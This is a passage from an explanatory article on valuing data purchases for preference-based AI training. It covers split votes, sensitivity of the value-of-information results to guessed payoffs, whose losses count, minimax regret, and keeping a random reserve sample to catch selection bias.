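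Small pilots also make camps look slightly less common than they are. Saravanan and colleagues show that the simplest estimate of τ from n single votes is too low by (1 − μ²)/n on average. With 20 votes split evenly, the shortfall is 0.05, a third of the threshold they used for personalising. They also give a corrected formula.

Step 3 can save a lot of money, as a case from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic shows. *Value of information analysis for pandemic response* (Eze, Geard and colleagues, 2023) considers a community of 450,000 people that had to decide how many intensive care beds to add, up to 200. Nobody knew how fast the virus spread, how severe cases would be or how infectious children were. In one group of scenarios, the projected shortage was either 552 or 1,406 beds depending on how infectious children were, but the best choice was to add 200 beds in both cases.

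Eze and colleagues slightly understated the value of learning about children alone when they concluded it was worth nothing, because they averaged the shortage over the other unknowns before choosing an action. If we use their scenarios but average the loss from each action instead, the information is worth about 2 beds, compared with 65 for perfect information. Both figures treat all scenarios as equally likely and count a surplus bed as heavily as a missing one. Research on children would still have been a low priority. But a developer who copies the method should average the loss from each action, because averaging an unknown first can hide cases in which learning it would change the decision.

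Steps 5 and 6 should account for the value lost while waiting for data. Dymock and colleagues illustrate their method with a simulated trial that compares protecting babies from a respiratory virus by treating them or by vaccinating their mothers. In one run, the first results favoured vaccination, but current practice was to treat the baby. Even perfect information then had a net value of about −74 million Australian dollars, because babies would have kept getting the less cost-effective protection until the information arrived. In the split-vote example, if the choice will last a year and collecting the data takes one month, the pair is worth about 10 points instead of 11.

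Dymock and colleagues' stopping rule evaluates only the next batch, so it can stop too early. They acknowledge that the choice is difficult when the next batch seems not worth collecting but perfect information would be. They suggest looking one or two batches further ahead, although in their example one extra batch increased the calculation time from a few seconds to about three days. The developer who can't personalise faces this problem when collecting one kind of data at a time, and can avoid it by treating repeats and abstentions as a single batch.

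In 10,000 simulated trials of one scenario, the rule led to the better option 93.5% of the time and used an average of 1,538 participants out of a possible 2,000. In 10,000 trials of a second scenario, it led to the better option 97% of the time and used an average of 1,205.

### How wrong the guesses can be

The payoffs in the example are guesses, as they would be in most real projects. The next table shows how the results change when we vary one value at a time. When we vary the probability of noise, we keep the probabilities of the other two cases in the same ratio.

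| Change | Repeats | Abstentions | Both | Best purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 1.0 | 11.0 | Both |
| Denoising two camps loses 30 instead of 40 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 11.0 | Both |
| Denoising two camps loses 50 | 6.5 | 0 | 11.0 | Both |
| Asking people who waver loses 5 instead of 10 | 5.0 | 0 | 8.0 | Both |
| Noise is 75% likely | 6.3 | 2.8 | 9.1 | Both |
| Noise is 90% likely | 2.5 | 1.1 | 3.6 | Nothing |
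| Every loss is 40% as large | 2.6 | 0.4 | 4.4 | Nothing |

Changing the guesses greatly changes the value of abstentions alone, but hardly affects the decision to buy both. At 75% noise, the value of the pair is the sum of the separate values, because the developer would already be denoising and each kind of data removes a different risk. So repeats and abstentions are not complements in every decision. Chen and Waggoner prove more generally that the relationship between signals depends on the decision as well as on the signals.

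The last row matters because the losses depend on how many people the decision affects. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) advises analysts to test different population sizes, because the true number is uncertain. If the example's figures assume 100,000 users and the feature attracts only 40,000, the developer shouldn't buy any data.

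### Whose losses count

People can agree on which data to buy even if they disagree about how many points are lost by ignoring a group's values. Dymock and colleagues expect that agreeing on payoffs will be difficult, and their example involved only medical visits and money. But with the other figures unchanged, buying both kinds of data at once is the best choice whenever denoising two camps loses more than 12 points, so someone who puts the loss at 30 and someone who puts it at 400 can support the same plan.

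Denoising is the best action without data only if its loss with two camps is below 26 points. A team that refuses to name a figure but denoises by default has still, in effect, chosen one below 26, perhaps without discussing it.

Low weights are more worrying because they can stop the developer from looking for the harm. In the intensive care study, Eze and colleagues varied the weight they gave to the loss a surplus COVID bed causes patients with other diseases. With a weight of zero, even perfect information was worthless, because the best plan was always to buy as many beds as possible. At higher weights, information was worth up to 65 beds when there was no prior knowledge of the outbreak.

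The same thing happens in the split-vote example if the developer counts all losses to the two camps at a quarter of their size. Repeats are then worth 2.5 points, which is less than they cost, so the developer buys only abstentions and never finds out whether the camps exist.

The decision rule can also hide a small group's preference. If 3% of people firmly prefer one reply and everyone else firmly prefers the other, τ is only about 0.12. Saravanan and colleagues' rule, with its threshold of 0.15, would average out that group's preference, however badly the popular reply served the group. A developer should therefore estimate losses separately for groups that might suffer unusual harm, and set limits on harms that no gain to the majority can justify.

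Those estimates need enough data from each group. A random panel of 400 people includes only about 20 from a group that makes up 5% of users. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) finds that an earlier training method designed to protect the worst-off group does much worse when the groups supply very unequal amounts of data. Its alternative reduces the problem by learning traits that groups have in common. The developer can also recruit more people from the small group, then weight their answers to match the group's share of users if the decision needs an overall average.

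### Deciding without probabilities

A developer who distrusts the 60%, 25% and 15% can instead use minimax regret, which means choosing the action with the smallest worst-case regret. Savage proposed this rule in 1951. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) favours it and notes that Bayesian statisticians have long struggled to give guidance on credible priors.

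In the example, the largest regrets are 40 for denoising, 30 for personalising and 20 for asking, so the developer asks. Repeats would reduce the largest regret to 10, since the developer could personalise if there were two camps and ask otherwise. Abstentions alone would leave it at 20, and both together would reduce it to zero. The three purchases rank the same as before.

The developer can reduce the largest regret further by randomly assigning users to different actions. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) explains that when there are two actions and either could be better, the minimax-regret solution always mixes them. Here, personalising for a random third of users and asking the rest reduces the largest regret from 20 to 13.3 without any new data. Perfect information is then worth 13.3 points by this standard, still well above the cost of the pair.

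Minimising regret also differs from avoiding the worst payoff. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a policy with the best one for the same plausible reward function, because the worst-case payoff is not always the right standard. If the developer in the example can't personalise and there are two camps, asking loses 20 points, but no available action does better. Asking therefore has zero regret in that case, so the unavoidable loss doesn't influence the choice.

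Minimax regret still requires payoffs, and it ignores how likely each case is. If noise were 90% likely, the developer would do better on average to buy nothing, but a developer following minimax regret would still buy both kinds of data. The rule is a useful check when the probabilities are little more than guesses, but the developer has less reason to ignore them after a good pilot.

### Keeping a random sample in reserve

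Data selected for one purpose can be less useful for another than data selected at random. In *Diversity-Aware Active Learning Builds Materials Datasets for Current and Future Objectives*, Espinosa Castañeda, Dale and colleagues (2026) selected materials from databases to help a model predict one property, such as stiffness, and then used the same data to predict two others. Compared with random selection, the standard method reduced prediction error by 6.64% for the chosen property and increased it by 2.33% for the others.

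Adding some randomness to the selection scores nearly removed that loss. Prediction error was 7.84% lower than with random selection for the chosen property, and only 0.23% higher for the others. So, on average, selecting more broadly did not worsen predictions of the chosen property. Preferences may behave differently from materials, but a developer can protect against the same problem by choosing part of the sample at random.

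A random reserve also helps with cases the developer hasn't thought of. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) describes how the first classifier in a search for rare documents learns to recognise the kinds in its starting set and may give other kinds low scores, so the search never selects them. The people running the search can't correct this directly, because they don't know what is missing.

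Suppose a developer with money for 2,000 comparisons reserves 200 of them for requests drawn at random from real use. A type of request that makes up 2% of use has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in the reserve. A type that makes up 0.1% has only an 18% chance, so a reserve of this size will probably miss problems that rare.

The reserve has to come from all use, including conversations that nobody complained about. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that human graders often see interactions because of a complaint or a flag. If users reject 20% of replies, and rejected replies are twice as likely as accepted ones to reach a grader, 33% of the graded replies will be rejections. Collecting more labels the same way only makes the developer more confident in the wrong figure. To correct it, the developer needs to know each interaction's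 chance of selection, which must be above zero.

Keeping the reserve gives up the improvement that 200 targeted labels would have brought. For training, that may be very little, since Oh and colleagues found no consistent advantage in targeted selection. The loss is greater when only a few kinds of prompt affect the decision, and a developer who can afford only 50 labels may not be able to spare any.

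The pilot's random queries can form the first part of the reserve, since they already include repeats and abstentions. If the developer has no later decision in mind, they can still value further labels with a method from Jackson and colleagues' guide, which treats the estimate itself as the decision and measures how much the new data would reduce its variance. The developer should also store who gave each answer, when they gave it, which options the screen offered and how likely the query was to be selected. These records take almost no effort to keep, and nobody can reconstruct them later from a file of winning and losing replies.
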